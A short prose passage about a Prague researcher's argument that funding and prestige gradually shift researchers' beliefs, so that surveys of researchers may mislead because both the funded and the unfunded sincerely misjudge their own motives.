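Even a good survey might give a misleading answer. The Prague researcher argued that people seldom decide to do harm for a lot of money, and that more often their beliefs gradually change until the well-paid or prestigious option seems harmless, or even helpful. Researchers whose beliefs had changed this way would sincerely report that they had followed the evidence. Theorists who couldn't get a grant might just as sincerely blame the funder for a rejection that had other causes.
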